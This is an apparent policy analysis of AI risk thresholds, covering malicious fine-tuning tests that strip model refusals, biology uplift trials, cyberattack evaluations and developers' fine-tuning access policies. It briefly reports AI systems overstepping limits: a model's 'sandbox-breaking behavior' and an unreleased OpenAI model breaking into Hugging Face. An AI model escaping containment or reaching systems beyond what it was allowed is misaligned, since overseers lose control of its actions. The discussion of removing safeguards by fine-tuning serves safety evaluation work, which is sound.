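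Leaving out malicious fine-tuning may have affected Meta's results. In some hacking challenges, models described a solution in general terms instead of carrying it out, which Meta thought might be an effect of safety training. Meta acknowledged that a fuller assessment would include malicious fine-tuning and said it planned to add this. Its decision to release the model is easier to defend than its reasoning about attackers, because Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional-level challenges, while the three open-weight models that Meta chose for comparison solved between 7 and 11. One of those three was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released partly because it added little risk and which Meta then used as part of its standard for judging a new model.

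The British and American governments' AI testing bodies examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company published its weights. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), does not mention fine-tuning. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so removing refusals would probably have made little difference to the scores, though specialised training might have raised them. The assessment covered only cybersecurity, and OpenAI's results suggest that removing refusals matters more in biology.

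Even without fine-tuning, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of 10 attempts, compared with six or seven of 10 for the best hosted models. The network had no active defenders, and the testers estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A year earlier, neither the altered gpt-oss nor o3 had completed an attack on any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, but those networks were different, so the results are not directly comparable. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

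Z.AI took a more cautious approach with GLM-5.3 in August. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, and planned to publish the weights two weeks after launch, following further safety evaluation. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights. Wagner was not a fully outside observer, because Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.AI.

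In that framework, from November 2026, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They would allow an unrestricted release only if the risk remained broadly acceptable for maliciously altered versions of the model as well as the original. They also recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change in training, tools or form of release, and periodically reviewing whether a series of small increases has changed what is safe to publish. They mention safety evaluations when describing the GLM-5.3 release but do not specify whether these included malicious fine-tuning.

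Developers who follow this advice will have to design much of the test themselves, because there is no standard procedure. Casper and colleagues explain that results can vary greatly with the attacker's training data and settings, and that a model may withstand one attack but not another. Most research has also focused on fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in other ways, such as editing its weights or merging it with another model. A developer could therefore run a weak attack, find little danger and report the result as a worst case. To make a worst-case result credible, the developer would need to disclose how strong an attacker it assumed and let outsiders examine the method, as OpenAI did with METR.

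Companies that offer hosted fine-tuning have reason to run these tests too. The attacker OpenAI imagined needed computing power and systems for reinforcement learning, and a hosted service can supply both. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, which lets customers use their own data and training methods. The company acknowledges that this allows more serious misuse than ordinary access to a model does, though less serious than publishing the weights would. A host could learn from a malicious fine-tuning test how much harm its screening and monitoring have to prevent.

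## Human trials and expert comparisons: what level of capability matters

A malicious fine-tuning test measures what an altered model can do on its own, but most developers' biological thresholds depend on what a person can do with the model's help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) compared the frameworks of six companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found slight variations on a single threshold. A model crosses it if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. "Significantly" has no agreed meaning, so each developer has to judge how much help counts as significant.

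### How an uplift trial works

The most direct evidence comes from an uplift trial, in which researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and randomly split them into two groups. One group works with ordinary tools, such as search engines and online videos, and the other also has the model. Random assignment makes the groups similar in skill on average, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in results to the model.

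If a share *p*₀ of the comparison group succeeds and a share *p*₁ of the group with the model succeeds, the absolute uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀ and the relative uplift is *p*₁/*p*₀. These can give very different impressions. A model that raised someone's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million would triple it but add little risk per person.

Researchers cannot ask participants to make a weapon, so they substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills. They also remove as many of the model's refusals and filters as they can. Otherwise the trial would partly measure safeguards that an attacker could remove by fine-tuning.

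### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

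Of these participants, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with the models having greatly reduced the completion rate or more than doubled it.

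The interval is wide because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and the experts and professional forecasters they surveyed predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it cannot rule out a meaningful effect on the whole sequence.

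The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with models than without. A statistical analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, it suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chances on a typical task.

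The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, recruit someone with experience, or fine-tune a model for the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

More than half of the novices in the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, although the researchers had expected this to require skills that people normally learn in person. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial supports them on cell culture, but very few people completed the harder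 tasks.

### Why written tests show more uplift

Trials on paper and on computers have produced far larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biosecurity question sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts without AI help, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

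One of these sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped test gpt-oss, developed it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The experts' score looks low partly because each question has between four and ten statements, and a correct answer has to identify every true one. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. These comparisons are good evidence that models have extensive knowledge of virology, but they do not show that a model can replace a virologist in the laboratory.

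Several differences help explain why the laboratory trial found so little uplift. Experts write the test questions and include the relevant details, whereas a novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter. Novices also struggle to recognise a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues found that even on written problems, models working alone often outperformed novices using them. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

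The models also frequently gave wrong advice, for instance about which materials and method to use for assembling DNA. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported this finding from a study by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of participants' conversations with the models. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore only part of the problem. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

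Errors also matter more in a long procedure than in a test. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, and a novice who follows the model's advice gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of completing all 20 without an error is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If better advice raises the success rate for each step to 99%, that chance rises to about 82%. This calculation is too simple, because real novices can repeat failed steps. Still, a model could do well on a test and be a poor guide to a long procedure, and a fairly small improvement in accuracy could greatly increase the number of people who succeed.

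### Developers' own trials

Developers' trials have been smaller and have mostly tested planning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of the seven developers it examined. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Outside graders scored the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in its trials, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

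In April 2026 Anthropic described a harder trial in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 kinds of critical failure, any of which would make it fail. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, versus 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. They also did significantly better than people with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

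This trial shows that the model helped trained biologists but did not make up for all their gaps in knowledge. It provides less evidence about novices. The groups were small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and six in the comparison group. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using its predecessor, perhaps by chance or because they had three days instead of four to use their 16 hours. A trial of this size can detect a large difference between models, but not the exact point at which one crosses a threshold.

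Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert a meaningful amount of time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several experts found that the model helped most on subjects they knew least about. This might suggest that novices would benefit more, but one expert cautioned that people also find it harder to notice errors outside their own field.

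The same model can outperform experts on one test and trail them on another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model beat the typical expert on virology troubleshooting but scored below the experts' 54% at finding errors in published laboratory procedures. A rule that restricted access once a model "matched experts" would therefore depend heavily on which test was used.

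### Direct evidence in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a model can carry out much of an attack itself, so testers can measure the dangerous ability without recruiting novices. They give the model real software and see whether it finds a flaw and writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw.

By 2026 the leading models, including OpenAI's Astra, could exploit flaws that nobody had reported before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it could have given attackers exploits for unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

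Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Published flaws may have appeared in a model's training data, so Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser is more convincing. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results in searches for vulnerabilities, even though the bugs remaining after earlier rounds were fewer and subtler.

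Finding and exploiting a flaw is only part of a large attack. OpenAI noted in March 2026 that its simulated networks lacked the active defences and everyday clutter of real ones. GPT-5.4 completed 11 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, but failed the one that required working around a network's detection rules. For this reason, OpenAI considers excellent scores on its three main tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability.

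The case for restricting access is still stronger here than in biology, because the tests come much closer to the actual harm. Restriction also has a more immediate downside. Mozilla used the model to find flaws so that it could fix them, and a rule that kept defenders from adapting such models to their own software would leave some flaws open for longer.

### Precautionary classification

Developers have often had to classify a model before they had good evidence. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) said the company would treat the model as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had explained that the company did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which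 safeguards were sufficient. It also acknowledged that the company's assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how people would make weapons.

The laboratory trial does not show that this was a mistake, because participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks and the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the completion rate. It does suggest that "High" in 2025 meant a model that might help novices, since nobody had shown that it did. OpenAI similarly classified GPT-5.4 as High in cybersecurity because the model had passed all the company's warning tests and OpenAI could not rule out High capability.

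Anthropic has done the same with CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers help with known weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed this threshold, but it applied strong safeguards anyway. In September, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic has judged each of its models so far to be below it, but with decreasing confidence. In June 2026 it called the judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it had changed the threshold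 from AI that could "significantly help" such attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

Anthropic had given notice of a change in April. It argued that many models already met the old wording, read literally, because they made experts more productive, and that this was not the danger it had in mind. That argument is fair, but Anthropic made the revision as its models were getting closer to the threshold, and a model that might have crossed the old threshold did not cross the new one. Outsiders would find such changes easier to trust if a developer kept reporting results against both versions.

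Anthropic asked teams to work on test scenarios with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2, but he asked what result would have changed Anthropic's decision and doubted that these methods would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September, also accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the previous version. It objected that the decision relied on subjective ratings from a few experts and that Anthropic had reported no independent check.

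Precaution makes sense when wrongly opening access would do much more damage than wrongly restricting it. This is clearest for open weights, because nobody can recall them. A developer should therefore need stronger evidence that a model is below a threshold before publishing its weights than before offering hosted fine-tuning.

### An illustrative decision rule

A simple formula can show how capability and access combine. It is only an illustration, and leaves out the benefits of access:

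added expected harm = *N* × *m* × Δ*p* × *D*.

*N* is the number of people with access, *m* is the share of them who are malicious, Δ*p* is the rise in a malicious user's chance of success, and *D* is the harm from a successful attack. The baseline for Δ*p* should be the same user's chance of success with other tools, including models already available.

Suppose a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, and society would accept at most one expected death a year from a new form of access. A host could offer fine-tuning to 100,000 customers, of whom one in 100,000 is malicious. If it vetted its customers, it would have 1,000, of whom one in a million is malicious. If the developer published the weights, two million people would use them, of whom one in 100,000 is malicious. All these numbers are invented. The table shows the expected deaths a year.

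| Rise in chance of success | Vetted hosted fine-tuning | Public hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 200 |

The weakest model would be acceptable under all three forms of access. The middle one would be too dangerous to publish but acceptable as a hosted service, and the strongest would be acceptable only for vetted customers. A single capability threshold would therefore be too strict for some forms of access or too lenient for others.

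If other safeguards, such as auditing and monitoring, stopped 99% of malicious customers from getting any benefit, the expected deaths from public fine-tuning of the strongest model would fall from 10 to 0.1. Vetting helps only if it keeps out malicious people. A host that turned away only honest customers would reduce *N* but raise *m* by the same factor, so the expected harm would stay the same.

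The share of malicious users is probably the least known term. People who want to cause mass casualties are rare and hide their intentions, and no trial can measure how many would try. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, which would make the result wrong by the same factor.

The rise in the chance of success is also very uncertain. The laboratory trial estimated a 1.42-fold increase, but the absolute rise depends on the starting chance. It would be about four in 10,000 if a novice's chance of a successful attack without AI were one in 1,000, but only about four in ten million if that chance were one in a million.

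The formula also treats all malicious users alike. A better version would calculate each group separately and add the results, because a model may give a small benefit to many novices and a large one to a few experts. For cybersecurity, it would have to count repeated attacks, since cybercriminals are more common than bioterrorists and can strike many times. It would also have to subtract the harm that defenders prevent with the same access.

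### Allowing for ability gained after testing

OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 system card that fine-tuning could bring out more ability than its tests did. A developer therefore needs a safety margin, and should restrict access once

measured ability + largest plausible gain after testing ≥ threshold.

In the worked example, the weakest model would cause 0.2 expected deaths a year as open weights, below the limit of one. But if fine-tuning could make it ten times as helpful, the figure would be 2. Before publishing the weights, the developer would have to show that a gain of more than fivefold was implausible.

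The evidence on how much fine-tuning adds is mixed. Extra training gave gpt-oss little beyond the removal of its refusals, while Z.AI attributed large gains in GLM-5.3's hacking ability to post-training. In biology, Hong and colleagues point to newer systems with specialised training that make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences and writing procedures, the kind of errors that held back the novices in their trial. In the example of the 20-step procedure, improving the advice from 90% to 99% accuracy made success nearly seven times as likely, so a margin of a few points on a written test might correspond to a large difference in risk.

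Most human trials do not measure this gain. Anthropic gave its participants a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, which tested how much the existing model could help but not what specialised training might add. A developer could instead run the trial with the model from its malicious fine-tuning test. This would be slow and expensive, and because models improve quickly, the results may be outdated by the time they appear. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended.

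A practical alternative is to act before a model reaches the main threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons before judging that any model had crossed CB-2. It proposes keeping such thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. A host could stop offering public fine-tuning at a warning level but keep offering ordinary chat, where its safeguards are stronger.

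The margin should also be larger for open weights than for hosted fine-tuning. A host only needs to allow for gains it might miss before it withdraws a model, while a developer that publishes weights has to allow for every improvement in data, tools and training methods for as long as people use the model.

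## Which models developers have opened to fine-tuning

Developers' policies leave most decisions about fine-tuning to their own judgement, so the models they have opened are the best guide to how they use that judgement. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers by the weights they had published and the models they let customers fine-tune. Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5, but the company offered supervised fine-tuning of three GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini. Google offered supervised fine-tuning of five Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time.

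In July 2025, an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's comparison listed Gemini 2.0 Flash as the only Google model open to fine-tuning, but Google widened access within a few months. The institute noted that Google had safety measures for its fine-tuning service but did not assess how well they worked.

Meta, DeepSeek and Z.AI published the weights of their leading models. xAI and Alibaba withheld the weights of their best models, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, but published those of older or less capable ones. OpenAI and Google also withheld the weights of their best models and published those of less capable ones, gpt-oss and Gemma. None of the published models had tamper-resistant safeguards.

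Companies with similar written thresholds therefore made very different choices. Thresholds also cannot fully explain Anthropic's caution. In 2024 it limited fine-tuning to the smallest Claude 3 model, before it judged that any of its models needed the stricter biological safeguards it later applied to Claude Opus 4.

### Changes during 2026

In May 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reported that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon's, although OpenAI had begun to close its own service. The open-weight developers replaced their models with much stronger ones. Microsoft (2026) added DeepSeek V4 to its cloud catalogue in May, and by November Baseten, a company that runs open models for businesses, was offering DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 through the same catalogue.

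| Developer | Open to fine-tuning in late 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Amazon still offered fine-tuning of Claude in May |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini; gpt-oss weights | Public service closing in stages; GPT-5 for selected customers |
| Google | Gemini models up to 2.5 Pro; Gemma weights | Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini in May |
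| DeepSeek | R1 weights | V4 and V4.1 Flash weights |
| Z.AI | GLM-4.6 weights | GLM-5.3 weights |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 weights | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro weights |
| Microsoft | Other developers' models | Its own MAI models as well |

The most capable models that anyone can fine-tune are now open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can carry out parts of real cyberattacks. A year earlier, the public could also fine-tune a leading American model through Google's hosted service. The models that OpenAI still lets the public fine-tune date from 2024 and early 2025.

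### How OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service

OpenAI opened its public fine-tuning service in August 2023 with GPT-3.5. It reported that by April 2024 thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. In August 2024 it added GPT-4o, then its main general-purpose model (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT-4o*, 2024). In 2025, o4-mini became the first OpenAI reasoning model that customers could fine-tune. OpenAI opened it to "verified organizations" (*Fine-tuning updates*) after a trial programme announced in December 2024.

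The public list then stopped keeping up with OpenAI's releases. In April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 launched, it still included no model from the GPT-5 family.

OpenAI announced the closure the following month and is carrying it out in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it extended this to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. According to Sawers, OpenAI confirmed that it would add no models or features in the meantime.

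Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model, which may be soon. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, so a customer who trained one of them on the last permitted day could use the result for only eight days. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini among the models that OpenAI withdrew on 23 October 2026. Because o4-mini was the only model OpenAI supported for reinforcement fine-tuning, public customers lost that method more than two months before the final deadline for training.

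### Fine-tuning of GPT-5 for selected customers

Some customers have been able to fine-tune GPT-5, but OpenAI never opened the model to fine-tuning on its public service. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* described a private trial of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 and said the company was working with "dozens of customers" before a wider release.

On 30 May 2026, three weeks after OpenAI shut out new customers, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, moved GPT-5 fine-tuning from a preview to a full commercial service for approved customers. According to its documentation, access is by invitation only, and interested customers should contact their Microsoft account team. Microsoft listed only GPT-5 and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, so the invitation did not extend to OpenAI's later models.

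The uses that companies have described for this kind of training are ordinary. AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, gives the example of Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin. Before Devin edits a program, it has to decide which files to change. Cognition used reinforcement fine-tuning for agents to improve this step, and scored each attempt against the files that users had actually modified. The score combined precision *P*, the share of selected files that were correct, with recall *R*, the share of correct files that the agent selected:

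*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that picked one of the two correct files and one unnecessary file would score 0.5. A host that offers this method has to examine both the training data and what the grader rewards, because someone could write a grader that rewards harmful answers.

GPT-5 is the most important case for thresholds because OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore let outsiders fine-tune a model above a threshold, but only those they had chosen. This selection resembles the trust-based access that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes.

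The biological classification probably was not the reason for the small number of customers, though. OpenAI presented the private trial as a way to refine the product, and o4-mini had also started with a limited trial. When GPT-5 launched, Microsoft's *GPT-5 in Azure AI Foundry* called the smallest version, GPT-5 nano, "the ideal target for fine‑tuning", which suggests that Microsoft expected fairly wide access to at least that version.

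The arrangement is also ending on OpenAI's own platform, where OpenAI will retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Fine-tuned versions normally shut down with the model they are based on, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Microsoft sets separate retirement dates for the models it hosts.

### Why OpenAI ended the public service

OpenAI gave a commercial and technical reason. In an email to developers quoted by Sawers, it said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". This is plausible, since many customers had fine-tuned models to get a consistent format or tone, which a better model can often produce from instructions alone.

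Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, agreed in part. In comments that Sawers reports, Voss said a few specialised companies were training models more than ever, while most engineers had moved their effort to prompts, tools and tests. This would explain why a public service might close just as a service for invited customers expanded. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells products for work on prompts, tools and tests and so has some interest in the conclusion that fine-tuning is in decline.

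OpenAI may also have been partly responsible for the low demand. From August 2025, customers who wanted better results could either tune an older model or use GPT-5 without tuning. As newer models improved, tuning an older one would have become less attractive, even to customers who would gladly have tuned GPT-5. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer complained that the choice of models had been limited anyway. OpenAI has not published figures on how many customers remained in 2026, so the large numbers from 2024 are weak evidence of demand when it closed the service.

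Cost is another possible explanation. Customers in the same discussion suspected a shortage of computing power, and a customer in another thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. The closure of fine-tuning also looks like part of a wider effort to cut products. Malay Mail's *End of side quest* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI was closing its video app Sora to concentrate on business tools, and that its head of applications had warned staff against "side quests". In June, OpenAI announced the end of Agent Builder and of its Evals platform, which customers used to test models.

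OpenAI's email and published timeline give no safety reason for the decision announced in May. The two events that most changed the company's safety practices in 2026 happened too late to have caused it. Its unreleased model broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September.

Microsoft's behaviour is further evidence that OpenAI did not consider these models too dangerous to tune. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) offered o4-mini training from more than 13 regions at lower prices. It had earlier promised existing customers that they could keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September, and that tuned versions of GPT-4.1 would remain available for a year after training ended. If OpenAI had thought that tuning made these models dangerous, it would presumably have tried to stop its largest partner from offering it. OpenAI also let its own customers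 continue tuning for eight months.

A safety motive is more plausible for OpenAI's failure to add newer models to the public list. OpenAI's policy would require sufficient safeguards for public fine-tuning of a model with High capability. Better screening, auditing and monitoring would have added to the cost of a service that already seemed to be losing customers, so safety requirements could have made fine-tuning less profitable even if they were not the stated reason for ending it. But OpenAI has not said this, and better base models, low demand and a wish to simplify its products are enough to explain the decision.

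### Services that fine-tune open-weight models

Customers who leave OpenAI can turn to companies that fine-tune open-weight models. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes a service that the cloud company Crusoe launched in July. The customer picks a model, uploads data and starts the job in a few clicks. Crusoe manages the machines and stops charging once the model stops improving. The customer can then run the tuned model on Crusoe's platform or download the weights to use anywhere.

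Crusoe could screen the data and test the tuned model, but it loses control of the model once the customer downloads it. The announcement does not mention vetting customers or screening their data. Anyone can already download the original weights, so strict rules at one such company would not stop a capable attacker. They could still hinder a less capable one, who might lack the computing power and expertise to tune a large model without such a service.

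The risk these services add depends on which models they offer. Microsoft introduced fine-tuning for four open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3. It promised to make them as easy to tune as OpenAI's models and to add a new tier for developers at half the usual global price. The four models are far less capable than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. A service that made the largest open-weight models equally easy to tune would do more to widen access to dangerous capabilities.

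Monitoring also varies by host. Baseten keeps no prompts or responses from the open models it runs on Microsoft's platform, a policy many businesses want for privacy. A host with this policy can still filter requests as they arrive, but it cannot review a suspicious customer's earlier requests.

A few services, including Thinking Machines' Tinker, offer deeper access. Amazon's Nova Forge gives customers checkpoints, saved copies of a model from partway through its training. If a checkpoint comes from before the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, the customer has no refusals to remove. The host then has to rely on choosing its customers well, screening their training and monitoring how they use the resulting model.

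### Microsoft's licensed weights

Microsoft has come closest to a middle course between hosted fine-tuning and open weights. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Build 2026* reported that developers could tune the weights of Microsoft's own MAI models, including MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with a trillion weights. A new method, Frontier Tuning, applies reinforcement learning to a company's own workflows. In Microsoft's internal test, a model tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 while running up to ten times more efficiently. A tuned small model can be much cheaper to run than an untuned large one, so OpenAI's argument that better models make fine-tuning unnecessary does not hold for every customer.

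*Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) reported in November that Microsoft would license the weights of its MAI models to companies, provided they run them only in Azure. Customers get more control over the model than hosted fine-tuning usually allows, and Microsoft can still cut off a customer that breaks the rules. The arrangement's safety depends on whether Azure physically prevents customers from copying the weights out. A licence alone would deter honest companies but not a thief or a malicious employee, and Microsoft could not recall a stolen copy.

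The risk also depends on which models the licence covers. The Decoder judged MAI-Thinking-1 roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2 on published benchmarks, so allowing customers to tune it probably added little to what they could already download. Microsoft's newer models are stronger. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a model for defensive security work, beat OpenAI's Astra on one cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. One benchmark result does not show that the two models are equally dangerous. But if Microsoft offered customers the weights of a model close to Astra, they would have the means to retrain abilities that OpenAI considers Critical.

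### Whether a crossed threshold has ever closed fine-tuning

No developer appears to have said publicly that it withheld fine-tuning from customers because a model had crossed a capability threshold. The nearest cases concern other kinds of access. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability, so the public could not fine-tune it either. Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons but did not announce that the model had crossed a threshold.

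OpenAI's record fits a rule against public fine-tuning of models it classifies as High. The public could tune GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had not classified as High, while only selected customers could tune GPT-5, which it had. But with so few models, the same pattern would appear if OpenAI simply opened older models first and then lost interest in the service. If OpenAI publicly explained its reason, readers would know which explanation is right, and customers and rivals would learn what safeguards OpenAI thinks a High model needs before the public can tune it.

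### Vetted access in cybersecurity and biology

Developers have been more explicit about restricting the use of dangerous abilities than about restricting fine-tuning. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive use of Astra, and has offered a specialised preview model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. OpenAI recommends that customers who have to replace that model by February 2027 use "The most capable cyber model available to you", so different customers evidently have access to different models.

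These arrangements depend on who the customer is and whether the work is defensive. They let customers use a model's hacking abilities, but OpenAI has not presented them as permission to retrain the model.

GPT-5 is the clearest example in biology of selective access to fine-tuning. Microsoft announced that access requires approval but did not list the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether it considers biological risk. An account manager might choose customers mainly for their commercial value. Even this would limit how many people have access and probably exclude most anonymous attackers, but it would not detect a malicious employee at an approved company.

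Other controls on fine-tuning services can resemble vetting but serve different purposes. Microsoft requires particular account roles for fine-tuning, and some roles let users train a model but not deploy it. The customer's own organisation assigns these roles, so they help it control its staff but don't tell Microsoft what it intends to do with the model. Microsoft's service also pauses reinforcement training when a job's cost reaches $5,000. This limit is a budget control, not a public safeguard, and the customer can resume the job.

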